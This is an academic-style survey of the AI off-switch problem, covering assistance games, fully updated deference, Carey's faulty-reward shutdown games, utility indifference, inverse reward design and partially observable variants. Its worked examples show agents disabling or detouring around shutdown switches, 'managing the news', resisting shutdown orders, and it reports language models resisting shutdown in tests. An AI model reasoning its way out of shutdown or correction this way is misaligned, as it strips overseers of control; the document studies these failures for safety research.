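The first term is what the agent gains by waiting instead of shutting down, because good actions still go ahead. The second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting, because the human stops bad actions. Both terms are positive if the agent assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, so even a very confident agent strictly prefers to wait.

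The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about U. If the human instead allowed the action with a fixed probability q, regardless of U, waiting would be worth q × E[U]. That is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0, so the agent would have no reason to defer.

### How much human error deference can survive

Now suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case.

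- Acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.
- Waiting is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

At p = 0.6, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6 − 10e. For any p above one half, waiting beats acting only if e is below 1 − p. An agent that acts alone does harm with probability 1 − p, so it defers only to a human who makes mistakes less often than it would. (For p below one half the alternative is shutting down, and the agent waits only if e is below p.)

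| p | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Error rate at which deference ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | any error |

The last row illustrates the paper's Corollary 1, that an agent certain of U defers only to a perfectly rational human, and even then gains nothing by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think this is always a fault. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

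The thresholds also depend on the stakes. If a bad action loses 100 points instead of 10, an agent that is 95% sure the action is good will defer to a human who errs up to 34% of the time. By deferring, the agent loses 10 points whenever the human blocks a good action, but avoids losing 100 whenever the human stops a bad one.

The paper's general formula covers an agent whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

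Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′(U) is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's worth, U, and C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would lose if the human overruled it at random. The first term is large when the agent is very uncertain and the human's decisions follow U closely.

Designers can make an agent more likely to defer by making it more uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the human does best when the agent is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. The loss from extra uncertainty grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from. In the example, suppose the evidence supports p = 0.95, but the designer makes the agent believe p = 0.6, and the human errs 20% of the time. The agent expects 4 points from waiting and 2 from acting,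 so it waits. The human then receives 7.5 points on average, rather than the 9 that acting would have brought.

### Obedience falls as the agent learns

The off-switch game takes the agent's uncertainty as given, but an agent that learns from people becomes less uncertain over time. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) replaces the single decision with a long series of orders. At each step, the agent receives an order from a noisily rational human who knows the intended reward. It estimates the reward from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best under its estimate. The paper compares this agent with one that always obeys, and calls the difference in reward the *autonomy advantage*.

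If the agent's model of the human is right, the optimal agent does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and it obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As its estimate of the reward approaches the true reward, it comes to follow an order only when that order is the best available. If the human gives the best order 70% of the time, the agent's rate of obedience falls towards 70%. In simulations with ten actions and ten reward features, obedience declined in this way while the agent's advantage over an obedient one (the autonomy advantage) rose. Less rational humans eventually gained more from a disobedient agent, but the gain came later because their orders were poorer evidence of the reward.

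### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sees this decline as a basic flaw in using uncertainty to keep an agent under control. He argues that once an agent has learned everything it can about the intended reward, it has no further reason to defer, and he calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell.

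In the article's example, an agent considers three theories equally likely: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. The agent rules out blue paperclips and has several options left.

| Option | Share of the attainable value the agent expects |
|---|---|
| Make only red paperclips, or only yellow staples | 50% |
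| Make half of each | 50% |
| Shut down and leave the humans to pursue their goal | Whatever the humans can achieve |
| Resist shutdown, find out which theory is right, then act on it | Nearly 100% |

If the first three rows were the only options, the agent would shut down whenever it expected the humans to achieve more than half of what it could. With a million theories instead of two, it would shut down even if it expected them to achieve only a tiny fraction of that. But the last option is better than shutting down unless the humans can do nearly as well without the agent, or learning sacrifices a lot of value.

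This can affect the agent's behaviour before it finishes learning. Suppose it puts p at 0.6 and the human errs 10% of the time, so that waiting is worth 5 points. If the agent could disable the switch and study the human until its own error rate was only 2%, that plan would be worth 10 × (0.6 − 0.02) = 5.8 points, so it would disable the switch while still unsure of the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged that their result assumes the human's decision about the switch is the agent's only source of information, and that an agent with other sources might disable its switch, learn from them and then decide.

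Russell replies that an agent that has learned correctly does what people want, so people lose nothing when it stops deferring. He thinks the paperclip example works only because the designer gave zero probability to everything except three kinds of office supplies, which nobody should do. An agent with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If observing could do harm, for example by blocking a railway line, the agent should propose it to the human like any other action.

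The off-switch numbers support this reply when the agent's model is right. An agent that errs 2% of the time earns the human 5.8 points by not deferring, while deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time would have earned 5, so the agent was right not to defer by the human's own standard.

Now suppose that the model is wrong. The action is harmful, but the agent has misread the evidence and is 99% sure that it is good. A human who errs only 5% of the time tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is good is still

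0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 84%,

so the agent expects to gain 6.8 points by going ahead, and the human loses 10. This agent reasons in the same way as the one that was right to overrule the human, and nothing in its own beliefs tells it which of the two it is. Russell's reply therefore holds only for agents with a good enough prior and likelihood, while people need an off switch most when these are bad.

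Astral Codex Ten says the central question is whether an agent can end up with a model of human preferences that is wrong and impossible to correct. Yudkowsky thinks this would happen with any learning rule that anyone now knows how to state. He adds that the agent will stop investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which may be long before it is certain. Russell answers that an imperfect model may be good enough. If maximising it gives people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they will still be far better off than they would be on their own.

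Whether errors in the model stay that small is an empirical question, but there is a theoretical reason to doubt that they do. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete description of someone's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses. If the things a person cares about compete for shared resources, an agent can keep gaining a little more of the things in the description by using up the things left out of it.

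Yudkowsky also argues that success would not make the agent *corrigible*, meaning willing to accept correction and shutdown. A perfect learning rule would produce an agent that nobody needed to stop, but if the rule contained a mistake, the agent would not let anyone edit the rule.

### Missing and extra features

Milli and colleagues simulated agents whose models of the reward had the wrong set of features. The agents used the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the reward that makes the human's orders most probable, without any prior. An agent whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than it would have been with the right model, and it still eventually reached the full autonomy advantage. An agent whose model was missing features was less obedient than it should have been and could earn less than an agent that simply obeyed. According to Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, an agent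 with such a model keeps making mistakes no matter how many orders it receives.

Suppose a car can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, and its model includes only rewards that rise steadily or fall steadily with speed. Medium speed is then never the single best choice. If a passenger who is in a hurry but gets carsick orders medium speed every day, the car will disregard the order every time.

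Milli and colleagues use this symptom as a test. An agent that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate and has heard only one order will follow it if some reward in the agent's model would make that order the best one. The agent therefore obeys the first ten orders unconditionally and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen to obey if it had heard only that order. If it would have refused too many, it concludes that its model is missing something and stays obedient. In the simulations, this agent did better than the ordinary learner when features were missing and equally well when none were. But the test detects only orders that no reward in the model would make best, so it would not catch an agent that had a plausible but wrong explanation for every order.

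The maximum-likelihood agent is also unaffected by a wrong estimate of how rational the human is. Changing that estimate multiplies all the inferred weights by the same number, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The optimal Bayesian agent is affected, because the estimate determines how much the orders outweigh its prior. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows that a programmer's error in the reward function can also remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command.

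### Repeated rounds and costly questions

The off-switch game also has only one round, a human who never errs, and no penalty for asking. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post on an AI alignment forum, changes these three features.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and a rational human tells it to shut down. In the one-round game the agent would comply, since it has learned that the action has negative value. But here 99 rounds remain, and the human may like the second action. If that action is worth +10 points with probability 0.6 and the agent can repeat it every round, staying on to propose it has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 × 99 = 594 points. The agent therefore disobeys the shutdown command, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the second action in the next.

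The post fixes this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the agent down. A rational human who expected anything good from the second action would say "wait", so the agent can conclude from a shutdown order that it has nothing useful left to offer. The fix depends on the human knowing what else the agent might propose and what it would be worth.

Human error matters more in long games because the agent may ask the human to approve a plan covering many rounds, and people find long plans hard to judge. The post suggests asking only about small, immediate actions. A commenter objects that small actions can also be hard to judge, since nobody could tell whether it was safe to send a particular string of bits over the internet.

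Asking about every small action also takes the human's time. In the example above, an agent that is 95% sure of an action gains at most 0.5 points by asking, so it will act without asking if the lost time is worth more than that. An agent that is 60% sure would ask even if the lost time were worth up to 4 points. Most people would prefer an assistant that works this way to one that asks permission before rinsing each plate. It still shuts down when told to, but it may act before anyone has the chance to tell it.

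In the post's examples, the agents that disobeyed mostly paused or sought more information, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had rejected. The post suggests studying corrigibility as a matter of degree. In the comments, one of the post's advisers warns about agents that have finished learning from a wrong model. If such an agent is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream, asking for chocolate will not change its mind, because it may assume you are reluctant to admit to such a plain taste.

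### Learning from stated preferences

The original game doesn't specify where the agent's belief about U comes from. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the agent form its belief from a list of preferences that the human sends first, such as "I prefer the risotto with 6.5 units of butter to the one with 3.5". The agent uses the list to estimate how much the human would like a new recipe compared with the best one the human knows. It then cooks the new recipe, does nothing or lets the human decide. The human makes random mistakes, mostly between options of similar value, both in the list and in the later decision.

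An earlier version, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), also allowed for irrational humans. Benavoli and colleagues object that it treated irrational humans as trying to make things as bad as possible, and that its agent did not learn anyone's preferences. Using a more realistic model of the human, they prove four results.

| | Agent certain of the human's preferences | Agent uncertain |
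|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the amounts of error and uncertainty |

The last case can go either way. Suppose the agent expects the new recipe to be 2 points better than the old one, and the human perceives the difference with a random error whose standard deviation is 2. The paper's formula then gives these values:

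| Standard deviation of the agent's belief | Value of cooking at once | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.27 |

Only the most uncertain of these agents defers, although all four have the same best guess and the same human.

Here too, an agent defers less often when communication carries a penalty. If each message carries even a small penalty, an agent that is certain of the human's preferences never defers, even to a human who never errs.

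Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which agents learned from 30 noisy preferences. An agent that kept only its best estimate of the human's tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Agents that kept a probability distribution sometimes did, even when they only approximated it. The authors conclude that designers should not build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty. The simulation illustrates their theorem more than it tests it, since the first agent treats its estimate as certain by design. All the agents had the right model of how the human makes mistakes, and the human knew the agent's prior, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

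### Booking the hotel anyway

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) questions whether results of this kind can guarantee deference. Neth adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, can either book a hotel for Alice or ask her first. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 points to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she approves 90% of the time and the hotel is then worth 45 on average.

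Neth then supposes that her answer is misleading with probability ε. Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Asking is now worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The threshold is far below the 10% chance that Alice dislikes the hotel, because Rob expects her to lose only 5 points if she dislikes it and to gain 45 if she likes it.

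The original theorem drew on a result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average. Neth points out that deferring is different from receiving information, because an agent that defers also gives up the option of ignoring the answer. Suppose ε is 2% and Alice says no. Rob is now 84% sure she doesn't want the hotel, but the expected value of booking it is still 0.16 × 45 − 0.84 × 5, or about 3 points, so he would book it anyway rather than defer to her.

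How easily deference fails depends on the kind of mistakes the human makes as well as their frequency. In Neth's example, Alice is as likely to answer wrongly about a hotel she would love as about one she hardly cares about. If she were instead noisily rational, with a rationality parameter β of 0.2, she would err 27% of the time when the booking is worth 5 points to her, but 0.03% of the time when it is worth 40. Overall she would err in about 6% of cases, five times Neth's threshold, yet asking her would be worth about 40.2 points, so Rob would defer. This would not help with lies or self-deception, which may be most common when the stakes are high.

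Neth also doubts that AI agents will always value information. The theorem about free information assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Agents can rationally refuse free information if they give extra weight to the worst outcomes, do not assign precise probabilities, or see some chance that they will fail to update correctly. Limits on computation make that chance hard to eliminate.

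Neth accepts that an agent with a reasonable prior should not defer to an answer it rationally distrusts. But the off-switch game was meant to keep people safe without requiring designers to specify a reward function correctly, and the agent's decision to defer now depends on a prior that may be just as hard to specify. An agent programmed to believe that people never mislead it would understand them too poorly to be useful. Even if deference fails only rarely, a single failure to ask could do irreversible harm, as in a case Neth takes from Russell where an agent is confident in a plan to stop climate change that will permanently turn the sky orange.

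Neth sees a dilemma in trying to prove that an AI agent will defer. Strong assumptions about how the agent reasons and what it knows allow a proof, but real agents may not satisfy them, while little can be proved from weaker assumptions that cover more agents. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives deference and keeping the off switch accessible their own terms in the agent's utility function, instead of deriving deference from uncertainty. It weights these terms so heavily that no amount of task reward can outweigh them.

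## A shutdown order to an agent with a faulty reward function

The proof that an uncertain agent defers assumes that the true reward is among those the agent considers. Carey examines what happens when a programmer's mistake excludes the true reward. In Carey's games, the agent learns what the human wants from the human's orders. One agent in ten has a sign error in its reward function and assigns no probability to such an error.

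### A plus sign in place of a minus

The agent can take a safe path worth 1 point or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky path is worth 2 or −50. The human orders one of the paths, and the agent then decides which to take. It assumes that the human orders a path at random less than 1% of the time and otherwise orders the better one. An agent with a correct reward function that is ordered to take the safe path therefore concludes that θ is almost certainly 1, and obeys.

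A faulty agent has 2 + 52θ in its program, so it values the risky path at 2 or 54 points, both more than the safe path's 1 point. If this formula were right, nobody would have a reason to order the safe path, so the agent treats the order as a slip. Slips are equally likely whatever θ is, so the agent still gives the two values of θ even odds. It expects 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 54 = 28 points from the risky path and takes it.

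The table shows the result if the human cautiously orders the safe path every time.

| Agent | θ | Chance | Path taken | Human receives | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0 or 1 | 90% | Safe | 1 | 0.9 |
| Faulty | 0 | 5% | Risky | 2 | 0.1 |
| Faulty | 1 | 5% | Risky | −50 | −2.5 |

The total is −1.5. A human who orders the risky path when θ is 0 can raise it to −1.05, but no set of orders makes it positive. The last row always contributes −2.5, and the other 95% of cases can add at most 2 points each, or 0.95 × 2 = 1.9.

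Carey then puts an off switch partway along the risky path, where shutting down is worth 0. The faulty agent reaches the switch and the human orders it to shut down. The agent's formula values carrying on at 2 points or more for every θ, so this order also looks to the agent like a human mistake. The agent carries on, and the total is still −1.5.

### Repairing the switch

The obvious repair is to hard-code the shutdown, so that the agent obeys that one order without evaluating it. A faulty agent still walks up to the switch, because it doesn't expect anyone to use it, and then it stops. With the same cautious orders, the human receives 1 point from working agents and 0 from faulty ones, an average of 0.9. (A human who orders the risky path when θ is 0, and lets the agent finish it, would average 1.45.)

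This works only if the agent has to pass the switch. Carey next adds a detour that rejoins the risky path further on. The agent knows about the hard-coded shutdown and thinks there is at most a 0.25% chance that the human will order it by mistake. A mistaken shutdown would lose it 28 points, so it expects to lose up to 0.07 points by passing the switch. The detour loses it nothing, so the faulty agent takes it and the average falls back to −1.5.

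Programmers could instead reward the agent for shutting down. Carey tries a bonus of 100 points, although the human gains nothing from a shutdown. Faulty agents now go to the switch and turn themselves off, but so do working agents, and the human receives 0. A smaller bonus would not solve the problem. Working agents would shut down for any bonus above 2 points, because that is more than they can get elsewhere, and faulty agents would still prefer the detour if the bonus were below 2.

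*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends agents of this kind as a tripwire, because an AI that works out how to escape human control will then shut itself down. In Carey's game these agents are useless, but they never cause a 50-point loss. Such an agent becomes dangerous when it can't shut itself down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that it might then do harm deliberately to make its programmers press the button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is less serious than it looks.

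The last repair is Stuart Armstrong's idea of *utility indifference*. The agent is rewarded as much for shutting down as it would expect to earn by carrying on, so it should have no reason to seek or avoid the switch. In Carey's simple version, if the detour costs the agent 0.01, it passes the switch and obeys the shutdown order, and the average is 0.9 again, but if the detour gains it 0.01, perhaps because it can reuse the switch's parts, it takes the detour and the average is −1.5. Programmers could try to keep the agent exactly indifferent, but then its preferences would not determine what it does. If it broke every tie by obeying the human, it would defer wherever there was a switch, and there would be little point in giving it autonomy.

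Carey compares these failures with four conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent's utility function:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

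(A fifth condition, which Carey does not use, is that the agent should otherwise pursue its normal goal.)

| Version of the game | What a faulty agent does | Average for the human | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may ignore the switch | Carries on | −1.5 | 1 |
| Hard-coded shutdown, no detour | Stops | 0.9 | None in this game |
| Hard-coded shutdown, free detour | Takes the detour | −1.5 | 2 and 4 |
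| Bonus of 100 for shutting down | Turns itself off, as working agents do | 0 | 3 |
| Indifference, detour costs 0.01 | Stops | 0.9 | None in this game |
| Indifference, detour gains 0.01 | Takes the detour | −1.5 | 2 and 4 |

The detour violates the fourth condition as well as the second because it can also represent an agent that removes its own shutdown mechanism or gives the job to a machine without one.

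Soares and colleagues analysed a more careful form of indifference and found similar faults. Their agent has a normal utility function and a shutdown utility function. If someone presses the button, it receives its shutdown utility plus a correction equal to

E[normal utility | not pressed] − E[shutdown utility | pressed].

The agent then expects the same total reward whether or not anyone presses the button. It shuts down when told to, and it won't give up any reward to change the chance of a shutdown. But it plans as if no one will ever press the button. For example, if it writes the software for a building site's heavy machinery, it won't accept even a tiny inconvenience to make the machines stop on command.

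The agent can also gain by "managing the news". Suppose it receives 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails, so it expects 5 points if it only watches the toss. If it first builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, when the normal utility is 10. The correction then gives the agent 10 points on tails too. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third condition.

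In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to what agents give up under a newer approach, in which Cullen and colleagues train them to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects two coins. An agent with no preference about run length is equally likely to have a long or a short run, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

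### Rewards that the prior leaves out

When θ is 1, the intended value of the risky path is −50. The faulty formula does not give −50 for any value of θ, so the agent has in effect assigned the intended reward a prior probability of zero, and no order can raise that probability.

A small doubt would have been enough. Suppose the faulty agent had allowed a 1% chance that its sign was wrong, and assumed that the human orders the wrong path 0.5% of the time. An order for the safe path then has two explanations:

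- The sign is wrong, θ is 1 and the order is correct: 0.005 × 0.995 ≈ 0.005.
- The risky path really is better and the order is a slip: 0.995 × 0.005 ≈ 0.005.

The two possibilities are equally probable, so the risky path now has an expected value of about 0.5 × (−50) + 0.5 × 28 = −11, and the agent takes the safe path. But a programmer who thought to include this uncertainty would probably have checked the sign.

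The integrated Bayesian reward predictor has the same limitation. Take the office robot that gives even odds to "the human wants paperclips" and "the human wants pencils", and suppose that the human in fact wants it to make nothing. The human keeps saying "stop". The robot's model gives each "stop" a probability of 2% if the human wants paperclips, 1% if the human wants pencils, and 95% if the human wants nothing made. (These figures are illustrative, and each "stop" counts as separate evidence.)

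| Times the human says "stop" | Belief in "paperclips" if "nothing" has a prior of zero | Belief in "nothing" if its prior is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 67% | 0.006% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 89% | 16% |
| 4 | 94% | 91% |
| 5 | 97% | 99.8% |

If the robot gives what the human actually wants a prior probability of one in a million, it works out what that is after four or five protests. When that prior is zero, the protests make the robot increasingly confident that the human wants paperclips, because "paperclips" explains them slightly less badly than "pencils" does. Theorem 27 still holds, so the robot has no direct incentive to corrupt its feedback. Everitt and Hutter do not usually require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses.

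Soares and colleagues warned of this a year before the CIRL paper. In their example, programmers build an agent that is unsure what satisfies people but certain that it should maximise people's internal satisfaction. The programmers expect to correct the agent by telling it when they are dissatisfied. Instead, it investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

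Russell's answer is to use a broad prior. In the table, including the extra hypothesis in the prior is enough, even with very little probability. Carey replies that the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Programmers would have to use approximations, and could make mistakes in those too.

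### How much of the program has to work

A shutdown button is for cases in which everything else has gone wrong, so it should not depend on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being correct. It may still seem unfair to blame CIRL for a programmer's typing error, since any method fails if someone builds it badly enough. Carey accepts that some part of the system must work, and asks how large that part has to be.

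Carey would prefer a small shutdown module whose code people could rigorously verify. The rest of the agent should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some slight incentive to keep it, even when the agent's reward function is wrong. Carey thinks a CIRL agent could meet this description. Hard-coding the module makes the agent stop at a switch without anyone having to verify its whole prior, but the games with a detour show that the agent's reward function still determines whether it goes near a switch.

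The games also don't show how common such errors are, because Carey stipulates that 10% of agents have one. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is a credible sign that carrying on could end badly, and should make most agents more willing to stop. Thorstad says that anyone who denies this has to assume the agent is badly confused about human preferences, or largely indifferent to them, even when people state them emphatically. Carey's faulty agent is confused in this way, but Thorstad finds little evidence that real systems would be.

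The most detailed evidence Thorstad discusses is a test by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Clearer orders mostly worked on these models, but no wording would have made Carey's faulty agent comply.

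### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should not take even its own reward function literally. In their example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She never thinks of lava, so the function does not penalise it. *Inverse reward design* treats what she wrote as an observation about what she wants:

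P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the true reward that a robot following the written function would earn in the environment Alice had in mind, and β measures how good she is at writing reward functions. That environment contains no lava. A true reward that penalises lava therefore explains her choice as well as one that ignores it, and the robot keeps both possibilities open. In simulations, a robot that also planned cautiously went round the lava, even when its designer had given it no way to label lava and it had to work from raw sensor readings.

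This could catch Carey's sign error in some circumstances. Suppose the programmers tested their agent only with people for whom θ was 0. Both formulas then value the risky path at 2, so an agent that began by considering both signs equally likely would still do so after the tests. If it averaged the two formulas, it would take the risky path even when θ is 1, because the average of 54 and −50 is 2, which is more than the safe path offers. The agent therefore also has to be averse to risk. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several rules for this, such as maximising the worst-case reward.

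The method still needs the true reward to be in the space of rewards the agent considers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) says it assumes only that the agent has a prior over this space and can feasibly approximate the posterior, but the agent can't infer a reward whose prior is zero. The agent also has to know which environment the designer had in mind, and the designer has to have chosen a reward that works well there. If the programmers had tested the agent with θ = 1 and overlooked the loss of 50 points, the agent would count their approval as evidence for the plus sign.

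### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

An agent could also check whether any of its hypotheses explains what the human is doing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* with a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from people's pushes. Suppose someone pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot's model includes only the arm's distance from the table. If the push also lowers the arm a little, an ordinary learner concludes that the person wants the cup closer to the table.

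Bobu and colleagues' robot first asks whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change it understands. It estimates

β = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions of the push, taken here as 7 for an arm with seven joints. If someone pushes almost straight down, with a squared effort of 4 where 3.5 would have been enough, β is 7. If they push mostly sideways, with a squared effort of 13 where 3 would have been enough, β is 0.35. The robot converts β into a probability that the push concerned something in its model, and learns less when that probability is low.

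Twelve people then corrected the arm in four household tasks. When the robot's model lacked the feature they were correcting, the robot stayed significantly closer to the behaviour they wanted than one that learned from every push. When the model included the feature, the two robots did equally well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the method to demonstrations.

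The robot needed labelled examples of relevant and irrelevant pushes to interpret β, and the method assumes that people correct known features fairly efficiently. The robot also can't identify what its model lacks. Bobu and colleagues call the method a first step and say that a robot should ideally identify the missing feature and add it.

The arm was right to learn little from a push it didn't understand, but Carey's faulty agent carries on after a shutdown order because it learns nothing from the order. Detecting that it can't explain what the human is telling it would help only if the agent then stopped or obeyed.

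Milli and colleagues propose such a response, called *policy mixing*, in which the agent obeys unconditionally some of the time, and less often as the rounds go by. Their test on the first ten orders uses a simple version, in which the agent always obeys for a fixed trial period. If Carey's game had many rounds, the test would catch the sign error whenever θ was 1, because the human would keep ordering the safe path and no θ in the faulty formula would make that order best. The agent would then stay obedient.

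The test works only for maximum-likelihood agents. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear what simple property could reveal missing features to the optimal Bayesian agent. Carey describes a bug that the test would miss. In this example, the program stores "shut down" and "carry on" as a single action, and always carries on when it selects that action. The human orders a shutdown in every round, and the agent records that its model predicted each order perfectly. After the trial period, it permanently ignores shutdown orders.

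### Work from 2026

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the problem. It considers records in which an expert's decisions look poor, as a doctor's might if the doctor saw something that nobody wrote down. The method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. The size of that change measures how much the behaviour disagrees with the model, but the method attributes the disagreement to missing observations. A doctor who cares about something the model leaves out could produce the same mismatch.

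*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a learned reward transfers to new settings about as well as the expert's behaviour does, even if the expert is slightly mistaken about the task or acts more or less randomly than the learner assumes. The result holds only if some reward in the learner's space both explains the behaviour exactly and is close to the true reward. But with Carey's sign error, the closest value the agent can assign to the risky path when θ is 1 is 52 points too high.

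*IR³* (2026) compares a language model before and after training and reconstructs the reward that would account for the change, so that developers can look for signs of reward hacking. It tests the reconstruction on Llama-2-7B with five reward models known in advance. This external inspection would not depend on the agent doubting its own reward function, but developers would still have to recognise the error.

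## When the human cannot see what the agent sees

In CIRL, both players see the whole state of the world, and the human's only private knowledge is the intended reward. In practice, an agent that has read every file in a project, or a robot with sensors on its arm, often knows things that its user cannot check. In two models from 2024, each player sees only part of the state. The agent shares the human's reward in both models, yet it sometimes does best by acting without permission or hiding something from the human.

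### Running code without asking

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) keeps the choices of the original off-switch game, in which the agent can act, shut itself down or wait for the human's decision, but changes what the players know. Chance picks a state S, and each player receives a private observation that depends on it. The agent chooses based on its own observation. If it waits, the human uses theirs to decide whether to allow the action or switch the agent off. Both players then receive u_a(S) if the action went ahead and u_o(S) if it did not. An agent that acts at once has in effect disabled its off switch. The human is perfectly rational, and asking them carries no penalty.

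In the paper's main example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent has obtained some code, and only the agent knows whether it is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and leaving the code alone is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
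|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the agent always waits. A user on version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from allowing the code, and refuses. A user on version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, and allows it. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Now suppose the agent runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. Users make the same decisions as before when asked, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, higher than with any other pair of policies. The gain comes from users on version 1.0, who would have refused legacy code because it might have been modern. Users on version 2.0 lose a point whenever the code is legacy, and cannot stop it.

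Garber and colleagues cite their Proposition 4.3 for the conclusion that an agent may have reason to disable its switch even when the human is perfectly rational, but the file example, not the proposition, establishes this. The proposition concerns *redundant* observations, which add nothing to what the other player's observations reveal about the state. It shows that in some best pair of policies the agent always waits if its own observations are redundant, and never waits if the human's are, even if neither player knows the whole state. In the original off-switch game the human knew exactly what the action was worth, so the agent's observations were redundant and it could always wait. In the file example neither player's observations are redundant, because each player knows something that the other needs.

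### When better information reduces deference

The agent does not always wait more often when the human learns more or when the agent learns less. In a variant of the file game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

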